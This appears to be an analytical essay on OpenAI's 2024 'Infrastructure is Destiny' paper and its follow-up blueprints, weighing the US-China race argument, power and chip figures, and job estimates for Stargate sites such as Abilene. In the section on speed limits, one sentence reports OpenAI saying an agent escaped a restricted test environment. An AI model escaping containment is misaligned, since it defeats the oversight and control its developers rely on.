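# OpenAI's "Infrastructure Is Destiny" and its case for building AI infrastructure in the United States to compete with China

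## What OpenAI published and what it argued

OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) is a 15-page policy paper about the data centers and power plants that artificial intelligence needs. It argues that whoever builds this infrastructure will decide whether AI serves democracies or the government of China, and that the United States would gain jobs and growth by building it at home. OpenAI followed the paper with policy proposals in an "Infrastructure Blueprint" on November 13, 2024 and an "Economic Blueprint" on January 13, 2025, and has since lobbied for similar policies.

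A data center is a building or campus full of chips and servers that take a great deal of electricity to run and cool. It provides compute, the computing power that companies use to train AI models and run them for customers. Most of this compute comes from specialized chips such as GPUs. The industry measures a data center's size by the electricity it draws. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), OpenAI's sequel to the 2024 paper, says this is roughly enough to power a small American city.

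### From a White House meeting to a public paper

In mid-September 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went to the White House with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and other executives to discuss the power that AI data centers need. Later that month, a Bloomberg story published in The Irish Times as *OpenAI pitched US on unprecedented data centre buildout* (2024) reported that OpenAI had given officials a document on the benefits of building 5 GW data centers in various states.

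Five gigawatts would supply almost 3 million homes. Fortune (2024) put it at up to 100 times the needs of a standard large data center. Microsoft's data centers worldwide totaled 5 GW at the start of 2024, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. A source at OpenAI told the publication that the company's 5 GW figure was "illustrative" of the scale needed, not definitive.

The document was *Infrastructure is Destiny*, or an early version of it. Its cover is dated September 2024, but the file name includes 10.09.24, which in American order means October 9. Before the presidential election that November, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, gave the main results in an op-ed in The Hill, *Infrastructure is destiny in the AI era*. The full text came out in early November, when OpenAI attached it to a comment dated November 4 for the National Telecommunications and Information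 Administration, a federal agency that had asked for views on data center growth. Data Center Dynamics, which published the details, identified it as the pitch from September. Most likely, officials saw a version in September and OpenAI finished the public file in October.

### The argument, step by step

OpenAI took the title and the core of the paper from "Who will control the future of AI?", an article Altman published in the Washington Post on July 25, 2024. He wrote there that infrastructure "is destiny when it comes to AI." Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) listed infrastructure as one of four things he wanted the US to get right. The others were protection against the theft of AI models, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and some form of global governance, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The September paper developed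 only the infrastructure request.

OpenAI argued that the United States leads in AI today because of decisions made decades ago to lay fiber-optic and coaxial cable, which Congress reinforced with the bipartisan Telecommunications Act of 1996. It reasoned that a new technology needs new infrastructure, that capital flows determine where that infrastructure is built, and that its location determines which society leads and which lags.

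OpenAI cited a JP Morgan analysis that capital spending on AI already rivaled that of the mainframe era of the late 1960s and the fiber boom of the late 1990s. It also cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that data center growth would require about 47 GW of additional capacity in the US through 2030. An estimated $175 billion in infrastructure funds worldwide had yet to be committed to projects. Given demand on this scale, OpenAI treated construction as certain and only its location as undecided.

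The argument depends mostly on the next claim, that the capital will flow either to US-backed projects or to China-backed ones and "there is no third option." Altman had used the same sentence in July about a choice between political outcomes. In the passage, which Ma (2024) quoted in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat 'authoritarian AI'*, he contrasted a world in which the US and its allies spread the benefits of AI with one in which authoritarian "nations or movements" use it to expand their power. "Infrastructure Is Destiny" uses the sentence to forecast where investors will put their money, a narrower claim that evidence can refute.

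Lehane later gave the best reason to believe this, saying in November that only the US and China can build AI infrastructure at scale. If that is right, any other country that wants advanced AI has to get it from one of them. Albergotti (2024), in *Sam Altman's political 'guru' on the US election*, reports that Lehane compared the moment to the Bretton Woods conference of 1944, where governments built the postwar financial system on the dollar. Lehane described countries in parts of Africa, the Middle East and elsewhere as "swing states" that would have to align with Washington or Beijing.

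Altman argued in July that authoritarian governments would keep a close hold on the scientific, medical and educational benefits of AI to cement their own power. If they took the lead, he wrote, they would force companies to hand over user data, and they would develop new ways to spy on their citizens and new cyberweapons to use against other countries. OpenAI argued that US-backed projects would instead spread the benefits to as many people as possible.

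"Infrastructure Is Destiny" also argued that building in the United States would bring economic benefits. OpenAI estimated that a single 5 GW campus, with 2 million GPUs and $100 billion of investment, would create or support around 40,000 jobs in its state, and it compared the stakes with those of the New Deal. This economic argument does not depend on competition with China. A governor with no interest in Beijing could accept it, and a defense official could accept the rest of the case without it, which makes for a broad coalition. But the two arguments differ on where data centers need to be. OpenAI framed the contest with China around who backs a data center, and the "US-backed global infrastructure projects" it referred to could be in Texas or the Persian Gulf, whereas the local jobs depend on building in the United States.

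OpenAI concluded that the US can meet the challenge only if government and industry work together to attract investment and speed up construction. It left the specific policies for later.

For the claim that China is catching up, OpenAI supplied a one-page list:

- The Chinese government aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.
- It had recently approved 11 nuclear reactors at five sites, an investment of at least $31 billion, and had more reactors under construction than any other country. (OpenAI later built its 2025 sequel around electricity, under the name "electron gap.")
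- It planned eight computing hubs for a national network under a project called "Eastern Data and Western Computing," and had 17 pilot zones offering AI companies financial support and favorable local rules.
- Its Digital Silk Road, a program of technology projects abroad, had supported 155 AI-related projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017.
- Chinese developers had produced more than 230 large language models, a few of which OpenAI rated level with its own GPT-4o.

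The list is decent evidence that China is ambitious and that its government can get power plants approved. It is much weaker evidence for the premise about capital. OpenAI named no fund that had picked a Chinese project over an American one, and the Digital Silk Road count stops five years before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI also ranked China second to the US in computing capacity, so the threat it described was about where China was heading.

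### The November blueprint

Lehane, who presented the next document, served in the Clinton White House and as Al Gore's press secretary, then ran policy and communications at Airbnb. Lapowsky recounts in *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight* that Lehane also set up Fairshake, a political action committee through which the cryptocurrency industry fought candidates it disliked. He took over OpenAI's policy work in August 2024 and is now its chief global affairs officer. The Telecommunications Act, which features heavily in the company's argument, dates from his White House years, and he often tells the story of its passage.

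On November 13, 2024, eight days after Donald Trump won the presidential election, Lehane spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The transcript, CSIS's *Ensuring U.S. Leadership in AI* (2024), has him telling the audience that the world would run on either "democratic AI or autocratic AI" and that the way to judge the contest was by a "compute gap" between the two countries. His host was not entirely at arm's length: the CSIS official who introduced him looked forward to a partnership with OpenAI on the energy needs of AI. Lehane then went through the five proposals of OpenAI's *Infrastructure Blueprint for the US* (2024):

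1. **AI Economic Zones.** State and federal governments would together create areas with faster permits for AI infrastructure, including new solar and wind farms and idle nuclear reactors.
2. **A National Transmission Highway Act.** A law as ambitious as the 1956 act behind the interstate highways would supply the authority and money to expand power lines, fiber and gas pipelines.
3. **Government backstops.** The government would lower the risk for private investors in expensive energy projects, for instance by committing to buy the power.
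4. **A North American Compact for AI.** Countries of the Western Hemisphere would ease access to capital, supply chains and talent, and the group could later grow to take in other allies and partners, such as the United Arab Emirates.
5. **The nuclear Navy.** Builders of small civilian reactors would draw on the expertise of the US Navy, which operates about 100 small reactors in its submarines.

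Lehane went further than the paper on its third proposal, which is for the government to buy energy. At CSIS, he suggested that the government could commit to buying compute, which its own systems need anyway, to draw the waiting capital into the country.

### What January added

The Economic Blueprint, which OpenAI titled *AI in America* (2025), appeared a week before Trump's inauguration. It is nearly four times as long as the November document and covers much more than infrastructure. It also contains OpenAI's clearest account of what "democratic AI" means. The company defined it as AI shaped by values that the US has always stood for, and listed these:

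- a free market with free and fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following common-sense safety standards and answering for it when they don't;
- a bar on governments using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

Under this definition, whether AI is democratic depends on how markets and governments treat it, not on elections or whether the public has a say in what AI companies build. The third value would apply to the US government as much as to China's, although OpenAI wrote throughout as if AI built on American technology would meet the standard.

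Four of the five November proposals carried over with modest changes. The zones and the backstops stayed, and OpenAI now stated outright that private markets alone might not be able to pay for all the infrastructure. The transmission act became a call for "dramatically increased" federal spending on power and data lines. The North American compact widened into a Compact for AI among US allies and partners, with common security standards for members. OpenAI replaced the fifth proposal, on the Navy, with a general line about leading on fission, fusion and other energy sources. In November it had also suggested that states could ask for some compute to be reserved for public universities in return for subsidies, and it now wanted AI companies to be required to reserve it.

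The larger additions had little to do with construction. One was federal preemption, the replacement of state rules with national ones. OpenAI proposed a voluntary program in which AI companies would work with the federal government to design evaluations and test their models. Companies that joined would be exempt from state regulation of the risks that the national security agencies in the program handle. More broadly, OpenAI's announcement of the blueprint (2025) called for nationwide rules in place of a state-by-state "patchwork." To support this, Lehane wrote in the foreword that Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 stunted the country's car industry by making a person with a flag walk ahead of every car, while American officials backed the car and Washington built a national highway system.

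The other addition was access to training data. OpenAI wanted a guarantee that AI could learn from publicly available information "just like humans do," with protection for creators against unauthorized digital replicas of themselves. It also tied this to the rivalry, arguing that developers in other countries ignore the owners of intellectual property, so restrictions at home would only move the benefit to other economies. As with capital, the argument is that the activity will happen anyway and policy determines where.

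### First reactions

The earliest doubts were about engineering. Joe Dominguez, head of the nuclear power company Constellation Energy, told Bloomberg in September 2024 that he had heard Altman was talking about building five to seven data centers of 5 GW each. Dominguez did not think this was feasible, especially on a timetable that would help national security. John Ketchum of NextEra Energy, another large power company, was less skeptical. He said the US has places that can fit a 1 GW site, but finding one for 5 GW would take some work. When the paper surfaced in November, Data Center Dynamics called it "low on specifics." It also wrote of the blueprint that month that nobody yet knew whether such sites were economically or practically viable, and pointed out that Altman had invested in Oklo, a reactor company with several data center deals, while OpenAI was asking for help with nuclear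 power.

Bloomberg, in a report published by NDTV as *OpenAI Says US Allies Should Partner On AI To Take On China* (2024), called the November blueprint OpenAI's most detailed public suggestions yet for keeping the American lead in AI. Rebecca Heilweil was less enthusiastic in FedScoop's *OpenAI's new policy blueprint for AI imagines a role for government*. She saw the blueprint as giving the federal government an "aggressive role" and companies as using an unsettled moment in policy to press for projects that would benefit them.

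By January the coverage was mostly about Trump. Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"* (2025) noted that Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI, now had influence with the president-elect, and it interpreted the document as an attempt to show Republican and Democratic states what jobs and investment OpenAI could offer them. Bloomberg's story, republished by Advisor Perspectives as *OpenAI Emphasizes China Competition in Pitch to a New Washington* (2025), said the emphasis on China was likely to appeal to the new administration. It also reported that OpenAI had hired a lobbying firm run by Jeff Miller, who was well known in Trump's circle, and that Altman was giving $1 million to the inaugural fund. Calling this opportunism is only partly fair, because Altman had made the China argument in July, when nobody knew who would win the election, and OpenAI had pitched the data centers to the Biden White House.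 But OpenAI's language about freedom and regulation did change after the election.

David Robusto of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, focused on OpenAI's shift from its position two years earlier, when it had stressed the risks of its own models and the need for oversight. In ARI's *Star-Spangled AI*, he called the blueprint "one part policy and two parts politics" and objected that OpenAI conceded very little and asked for total preemption of state safety rules in return. "Total" overstates the text, since the voluntary program covers only the risks that national security agencies would handle, but it is close to the spirit of the announcement. Robusto also thought the document had some strong ideas, and he singled out the AI Economic Zones because permits can hold up energy projects for months or years.

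The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks, was similarly divided but far angrier. He said the rhetoric was so cynical that reading it made him feel ill. In *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, he summed up the company's position as wanting public money and "no enforced constraints" on its behavior. He thought companies could use the testing program as a shield and ignore it whenever it became inconvenient. But he agreed with most of the actual requests, especially those on infrastructure, though he would have preferred faster permits everywhere to special zones. He also suspected that several of the spending proposals were ways of getting the government to buy OpenAI's products.

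Albergotti (2025), in *OpenAI outlines how the US could lead the global AI race*, was the most favorable of the commentators. He argued that a modern grid would be worth having even if the grander hopes for AI came to nothing. He worried about the politics, because much of the public thinks developing AI is a bad idea and OpenAI would have to persuade taxpayers to support it as a new space race. The commentators gave little scrutiny to the premise about capital. Robusto listed the warning about the $175 billion among the document's more provocative claims and Mowshowitz treated it as a threat, but neither examined whether the money would go to China.

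## Whether data centers and electricity decide the contest with China

Later critics challenged premises that the first commentators had left alone. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by two law professors (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), makes the fullest case. It argues that a race needs a finish line and AI has none, because whatever one country works out the other soon learns. Its best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). OpenAI said little about how o1 worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors could see that the approach succeeded. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had mastered the same technique and released R1. If a lead lasts only months, building the most data centers does not settle who controls the technology, and the claim that "there is no third option" overlooks the most likely outcome,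 in which both countries have advanced AI and go on competing.

Arbel and Tokson also present a good counterargument to their own article. They admit that some technological leads have lasted for decades, notably in the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, because those leads depend on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to be the ultimate limits on AI. They would also accept an industrial policy for chips, data centers and power, which is much of what OpenAI wants, but they object to using the lead as a reason to skip the regulation that other industries face.

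Other critics look at who gains from talk of a race. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) described how industry and national security figures used such talk to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win state support for large-scale AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the result a "Regulation Sacrifice." Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), argues that the race for global dominance began as a fiction and that many of its promoters stand to benefit directly.

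Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, applies this to OpenAI. It cites a New Yorker report that Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people) and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official decided it was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal.

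OpenAI's argument can be self-interested and still be true, so the more useful part of the article is about China. China's national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party asks what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Kyle Chan of Brookings sees Chinese developers competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots, while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers.

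This is a strong objection to the view that China is racing to build AGI. It is weaker against OpenAI's 2024 paper, whose case requires only that China would build AI infrastructure, export it and gain influence that way. A country that concentrates on spreading cheap, useful AI could do that. Chinese ambitions may also be changing. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training."

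OpenAI has allies too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called in 2024 for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, then started a hedge fund that invests in both. Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has warned that China could overtake the US economically and militarily if it gets powerful AI first, though his main remedy is to restrict chip exports. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* falls between the two camps. Like OpenAI, it treats China's new power capacity as one of the foundations for using AI at scale, but it faults Washington for treating the contest as a simple race.

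### Where the $175 billion would have gone

OpenAI's claim about capital is the easiest to check, because the 2024 paper gives its source in a footnote. The $175 billion figure comes from Preqin, a financial data company, and measures uncommitted money in infrastructure funds. OpenAI filtered the data to energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities, so AI isn't among the sectors listed. Managers of such funds buy things like pipelines, wind farms and phone networks, often because these pay a steady income. OpenAI's January 2025 blueprint described the same $175 billion as money awaiting investment in "AI projects."

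That change matters because a fund that passes over a data center in Ohio can buy a Spanish solar farm or a Brazilian fiber network, or wait, and none of these choices helps the Chinese government. China's projects may not need the money either. OpenAI's own *Electrons Are Destiny* describes Party leaders ordering state banks to release capital, which suggests that the Chinese build-out would go ahead whatever the world's infrastructure funds decided.

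The $175 billion is also a small sum. It would not pay for two of the paper's $100 billion campuses, although funds usually borrow on top of what they put in, so it could go further. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, put the four companies' capital spending in 2025 at about $410 billion. Their plans for 2026, which Fortune listed in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), add up to as much as $740 billion. At that rate, $175 billion is less than three months of their spending, though some of that spending goes abroad and some is unrelated to AI.

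OpenAI was right that an enormous amount of money would go into AI infrastructure, and if anything its estimate was too low. But most of the money has come from American technology companies, which were never likely to invest it in China-backed projects, so there is very little support for the warning that capital would go to China if Washington didn't act.

### The electron gap

In September 2025 OpenAI shifted its argument from money to electricity. *Electrons Are Destiny* reports that China added 429 GW of new capacity in 2024, more than 8 GW a week and equal to a third of total US capacity (1,251 GW). China also had 33 nuclear reactors under construction, while the US had none. A month later, OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025) put the American addition at 51 GW, about an eighth of China's. The company called the difference an "electron gap" and asked the Trump administration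 to work with industry on building 100 GW a year. That would be roughly double the American pace but less than a quarter of China's.

Critics have mostly accepted the numbers, and Arbel and Tokson overstate them. They write that China added more capacity in 2024 than the entire US grid has, which is about three times the actual amount added.

A plant's capacity, though, is the most it can produce at any one moment. Its average output over a year is lower, because the sun sets, the wind drops, and operators shut plants down for repairs or when demand is low. A solar farm typically averages 15 to 25% of its capacity, a wind farm 25 to 35%, and a modern gas plant about 60%.

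These rates greatly reduce China's figure. Its National Energy Administration counted about 277 GW of solar and 80 GW of wind in the new capacity. Chinese farms are at the low end of the ranges, so the solar averages 42 GW at 15%, and the wind averages 20 GW at 25%. If the other 72 GW, most of it coal and gas, runs at half its capacity, it adds 36 GW. The total average output is about 98 GW, less than a quarter of the new capacity. The American figure shrinks by a similar proportion, since the US also built mostly solar that year, along with batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. So the gap in gigawatts is much smaller than OpenAI's figures suggest, but the ratio is still about eight to one.

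American AI may not need anything like 100 GW of new capacity a year. That much solar would average 25 GW of output at a 25% capacity factor, and that much gas would average 60 GW. Goldman Sachs estimated that data centers would need 47 GW in total through 2030. Even if they drew all of it around the clock, two years of solar construction at OpenAI's target rate would cover it, or one year of gas. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected in December 2024 that US data centers would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, up from 176 in 2023, which is an average increase of 17 to 46 GW. Both forecasts are old and may well be too low, given that Stargate alone has a goal of 10 GW. But a few years of construction at the target rate would exceed even much higher forecasts.

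OpenAI would answer that it wants more than data centers. *Electrons Are Destiny* presents new power as the basis for bringing chip plants, robotics and other manufacturing back to the US. That's a reasonable goal, but it makes 100 GW a year a target for the whole economy. China's 429 GW is also for its whole economy, and most of it will supply factories, homes and vehicles. The electron gap therefore shows how fast each country can build power plants, not how much electricity either has for AI.

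The better argument for OpenAI's position is that data centers need power at particular times and places. A company can't run a data center in Texas on the average output of solar farms in Nevada, and large transformers take years to arrive, so a developer can be short of power even in a country with plenty overall. Some of OpenAI's lesser-known proposals address this problem. It asked for priority access to transformers and gas turbines, and it offered to pause AI training runs when demand on the grid peaks, so that utilities could build less capacity. These measures would probably do more for AI in the next few years than matching China's total electricity supply.

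### Chips and export controls

China has the advantage in electricity but trails the United States in AI compute because of chips, so electricity alone has not decided the contest. OpenAI acknowledged the American lead in 2024, and the gap was still wide a year later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the US had about 75% of the performance of the large AI clusters it identified, and China about 15%. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper identified only a minority of the world's clusters and Chinese ones are hard to count, but the US is clearly ahead.

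Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The controls seem at least to have kept chips scarce there. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. She thinks spreading AI through industry suits them better.

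The controls have done less to hold back Chinese models. Arbel and Tokson point out that scarcity pushes Chinese labs to get more out of each chip. They add that reasoning models moved part of the contest from computing power to algorithms, where those labs could innovate. Asia Society argues that denying China chips can't offset its other strengths, such as electricity, robots and researchers. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and wants the world to run on American hardware.

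China has power but lacks the best chips, while American companies can get the chips but increasingly struggle to find enough electricity to run them. This makes the electron gap a more serious worry than the money premise. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make enough good chips, or make up for weaker ones by running more of them on cheap electricity, the US will lose its main advantage and still be short of power. OpenAI had good reason to call electricity a strategic asset, but "destiny" is too strong a word for one of several inputs, and for now chips matter more.

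### Cases that fit neither side

The United Arab Emirates complicates the idea that every country must choose between American and Chinese AI. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a program to help governments build data centers and offer its products to their citizens. The first project was Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi with the Emirati company G42 and several American partners. The UAE, already a candidate for OpenAI's compact, is a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties.

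G42 is fairly good evidence for Lehane's picture of "swing states." It sold its holdings in Chinese companies under American pressure before Microsoft invested in it in 2024, so it did face a choice. But the case fits poorly with the term "democratic AI." OpenAI's January 2025 definition rules out governments using AI to amass power and control their citizens, and putting American chips in a data center does nothing to stop an Emirati government from doing so. OpenAI replies in *Electrons Are Destiny* that authoritarian competitors are already exporting AI with surveillance built in, and that democracies have to offer something better or see other countries locked into it. That is a respectable argument for doing business in Abu Dhabi, but it is about American influence, and it only works if OpenAI and Washington are willing to enforce conditions on their partners.

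Europe is a milder exception. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories," or large computing centers, for about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, 2026). European governments obviously see this as a third option, but Amazon alone plans to spend about six times as much in 2026, and the European centers will most likely run on American-designed chips. Lehane's claim that only the US and China can build AI infrastructure therefore holds up reasonably well on scale.

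Chinese open-weight models are a bigger problem for OpenAI's argument. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. The Wire China credits recent releases from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI with setting the global standard for open models. A company in Ohio or Berlin can run one of these models in a local data center, on American chips, without sending any data to China. "Infrastructure Is Destiny" assumes that whoever backs a data center determines what kind of AI comes out of it, but with open weights, a data center built by one side can run a model made by the other.

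China's government can still influence such a model. Tech Policy Press noted that DeepSeek's R1 refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square, though it also found that Google's Gemini declined questions about Israel's prime minister. Users can retrain an open model to remove some of these refusals, which they can't do with a closed one. A downloaded model still poses a real risk to a democracy, but this differs from the 2024 paper's concern that Chinese-backed infrastructure would extend Chinese power abroad.

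OpenAI responded to the Chinese releases by releasing its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. The Wire China lists it among the American companies that changed their decisions on open models because of the Chinese ones. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that America needs both open and closed models, and that open ones suit customers who must keep their data at home. This policy is sensible, and more data centers would not have been a substitute for offering open models.

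### From a race to speed limits

By late 2026 OpenAI was calling for measures that the 2024 paper had left out. In the same September essay, Lehane proposed compatible international approaches to measuring what AI can do and to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop." He did not mention China. Curi (2026) reported in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that the company published proposed standards for classifying and reporting dangerous AI incidents on September 21, while American and Chinese officials were discussing how to notify each other of such incidents. Altman presented his case to the UN Security Council two days later.

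Shortly before the midterm elections, Lehane told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that OpenAI would talk more and more about "speed limits," meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then set out the principle in an essay on November 30. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that under the proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The company also said that in September it had temporarily halted training and tests of its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost," because an agent had escaped from a restricted test environment.

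The proposal lacks details it would need to work. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

OpenAI's call for shared rules is less of a reversal than it looks, because it returns to the global governance that Altman asked for in July 2024 and keeps some of the old reasoning. OpenAI says the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, which still assumes a race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman still write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Lehane told VandeHei and Allen that OpenAI wants the US to shape global standards, with AI built on democratic values. An American lead in compute could help with that, because a country with a large share of the world's data centers has more to offer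 or withhold in a negotiation.

But the two positions conflict over China. By OpenAI's 2024 reasoning, a limit that applies only to the US and its allies would hand the future to Beijing. A limit that includes China would require its government to help write the rules and follow them. Such an agreement is a third option, and it may not be far-fetched. On November 20, as jacquesthibs recounts, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though neither government has given much detail. Days earlier, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

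Talk of a race in 2024 and 2025 makes such an agreement harder to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if people come to believe there is a race. Arbel and Tokson argue that investment has the same effect, because each side takes the other's building as a sign of hostile intent. OpenAI could support shared limits and still reasonably argue for more American data centers, because people would want computing power to run whatever models the limits allowed. But it would then be hard for OpenAI to keep arguing that the data centers are urgent because China will otherwise win.

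## What host communities gain and what they pay

OpenAI promised around 40,000 jobs in a host state. Towns with Stargate data centers can check parts of that promise. Stargate is the building program that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025.

### How OpenAI estimated the jobs

OpenAI began with a profile of one 5 GW campus with $100 billion of investment, 14,000 construction workers, and 4,000 permanent staff, or 80 per 100 MW. It assumed the campus would earn $40 billion a year and spend about $28 billion. It then ran these figures through an input-output model from IMPLAN.

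Such a model follows money from one industry to the next using fixed ratios. When a data center pays a power company, the power company spends part of the money on fuel and repairs, its suppliers pay their own suppliers, and so on in ever smaller rounds. If *d* is the first round of spending and *A* is the table of ratios, total output is *d* + *Ad* + *A*²*d* + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*. The model turns that output into jobs at a fixed rate for each industry, then adds the jobs that workers support when they spend their wages. For Texas the results were:

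| | Direct jobs | Jobs at suppliers | Jobs from workers' spending | Total jobs | Added to state GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 14,000 | 8,378 | 21,962 | 44,340 | $7.1 billion |
| Operation, per year | 4,000 | 27,933 | 16,346 | 48,279 | $20.4 billion |

Once running, the campus would support about twelve jobs for each person it employs. Investors would spend $100 billion, or $25 million per permanent direct job. That is a very expensive way to create jobs, but the host town doesn't provide the money.

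OpenAI called the estimates "intentionally low" because they leave out new power plants and chip factories. It also left servers and software out of the construction figures, which was sensible because Texas makes few of them.

Other choices raise the estimates. The $40 billion in revenue and $28 billion in costs both came from OpenAI's internal analysis, and most of the estimated operating jobs depend on the cost figure. Electricity to run 5 GW continuously would cost about $3 billion a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. OpenAI didn't break down the other $25 billion, so outsiders can't tell how much of it a company would spend in Texas. Wages make up only a fifth of the $20.4 billion added to GDP, and much of the rest could go to owners in other states.

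OpenAI also labeled the jobs during operation "net new," which an input-output model cannot establish. The model assumes that spare workers and supplies are available at current prices, so it does not subtract the jobs people leave or the spending a project displaces. Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026) cites a CNBC report that electricians in Abilene, Texas, are moving to sites that pay at least triple. An input-output model would count each move as a new job without subtracting the job the electrician left.

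OpenAI's estimates differ most from others on employment after construction ends. OpenAI estimates that total employment will rise slightly, from 44,340 to 48,279. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobbying group, estimated in 2017 that a typical large data center supported 1,688 local jobs during construction and 157 a year afterward, a fall of about 90%. AI campuses are much bigger than the data centers of 2017, but employment still falls after they are built. Skinner (2026), in *How many jobs do data centers create?*, reports that large data centers often take thousands of people to build but employ dozens to a few hundred once they open.

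### Abilene, two years in

Abilene, a city in west Texas, hosts the first Stargate campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* put the campus's computing equipment at 824 MW in November 2026.

The Perryman Group's *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025) offers the closest comparison with OpenAI's estimates. The consultancy, which called the campus a "game-changer" for Abilene, also used an input-output model. It projected 31,050 job-years during construction (a job-year is one person working for one year), then 2,350 permanent jobs and $331 million a year in local output, including effects on other businesses. A 5 GW campus would be about six times Abilene's current size. Multiplying Perryman's figures by six gives about 14,000 jobs and $2 billion a year, compared with OpenAI's 48,000 jobs and $20 billion. Part of the gap exists because Perryman counted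 only the Abilene area, while OpenAI counted the whole state. But the gap in output is tenfold, much larger than the gap in jobs, most likely because of OpenAI's assumptions about revenue and costs.

For direct jobs, the numbers depend on who is speaking and when:

- In January 2025, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported a guaranteed minimum of 57 jobs, while the city's development agency expected 100 from the first phase. eWeek relayed a comparison with a nearby cheese packing plant, which was a fraction of the size and would employ five times as many people.
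- That May, in *Project Radiance* (2025), the Development Corporation of Abilene gave a figure of 400 for all eight buildings, a $47 billion investment.
- Construction Owners later reported about 300.
- By August 2026 Oracle, which runs the site, expected 1,000, according to Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026), in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies*.

These figures are all promises or forecasts, not payroll counts. OpenAI's assumption of 80 direct staff per 100 MW would give about 660, which is plausible but higher than most of the local estimates. Its construction figure may be too low, because Oracle says Abilene alone created 9,000 construction jobs, and OpenAI assumed only 14,000 for a campus several times as big.

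The construction boom has also strained housing, an effect that fixed-price models leave out. Hunt and colleagues found that average rent in Abilene had risen nearly 50% in a year to almost $2,600 a month, more than in Austin. Abilene Christian University said that over 100 incoming students had nowhere to live. A shelter worker told the reporters that finding a home for a family used to take just over a month and now takes up to six. He wasn't sure the data center was to blame, and Abilene already had a housing shortage, but thousands of workers arriving at once can only have made it worse.

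The steadiest benefit for Abilene is tax revenue. Perryman projected an extra $167 million a year in property tax for the school district and about $22 million for the city. The city's share is small because Abilene gave the project an 85% discount, which Gizmodo reports will last 20 years. If the discount applies to the whole bill, the city is giving up around $128 million a year, or $320,000 for each of the 400 jobs its agency expected. Save Abilene's *Abilene, Texas*, a page by local opponents, quotes University of Texas political scientist Nathan Jensen, who says such a discount makes no sense for a city that needs revenue. But the discount costs Abilene $128 million a year only if the developer, Crusoe, would have built there without it. Otherwise, the city gains about $22 million a year.

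New Mexico has gone further for the Stargate site in Santa Teresa. Doña Ana County approved a $165 billion industrial revenue bond, an arrangement that exempts a project from most property tax. D'Ammassa (2026) reported in *New Mexico puts $3M into Project Jupiter jobs in Santa Teresa* that the state is also paying over $3 million to support 95 hires there, which works out to more than $30,000 a job.

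### AI Economic Zones

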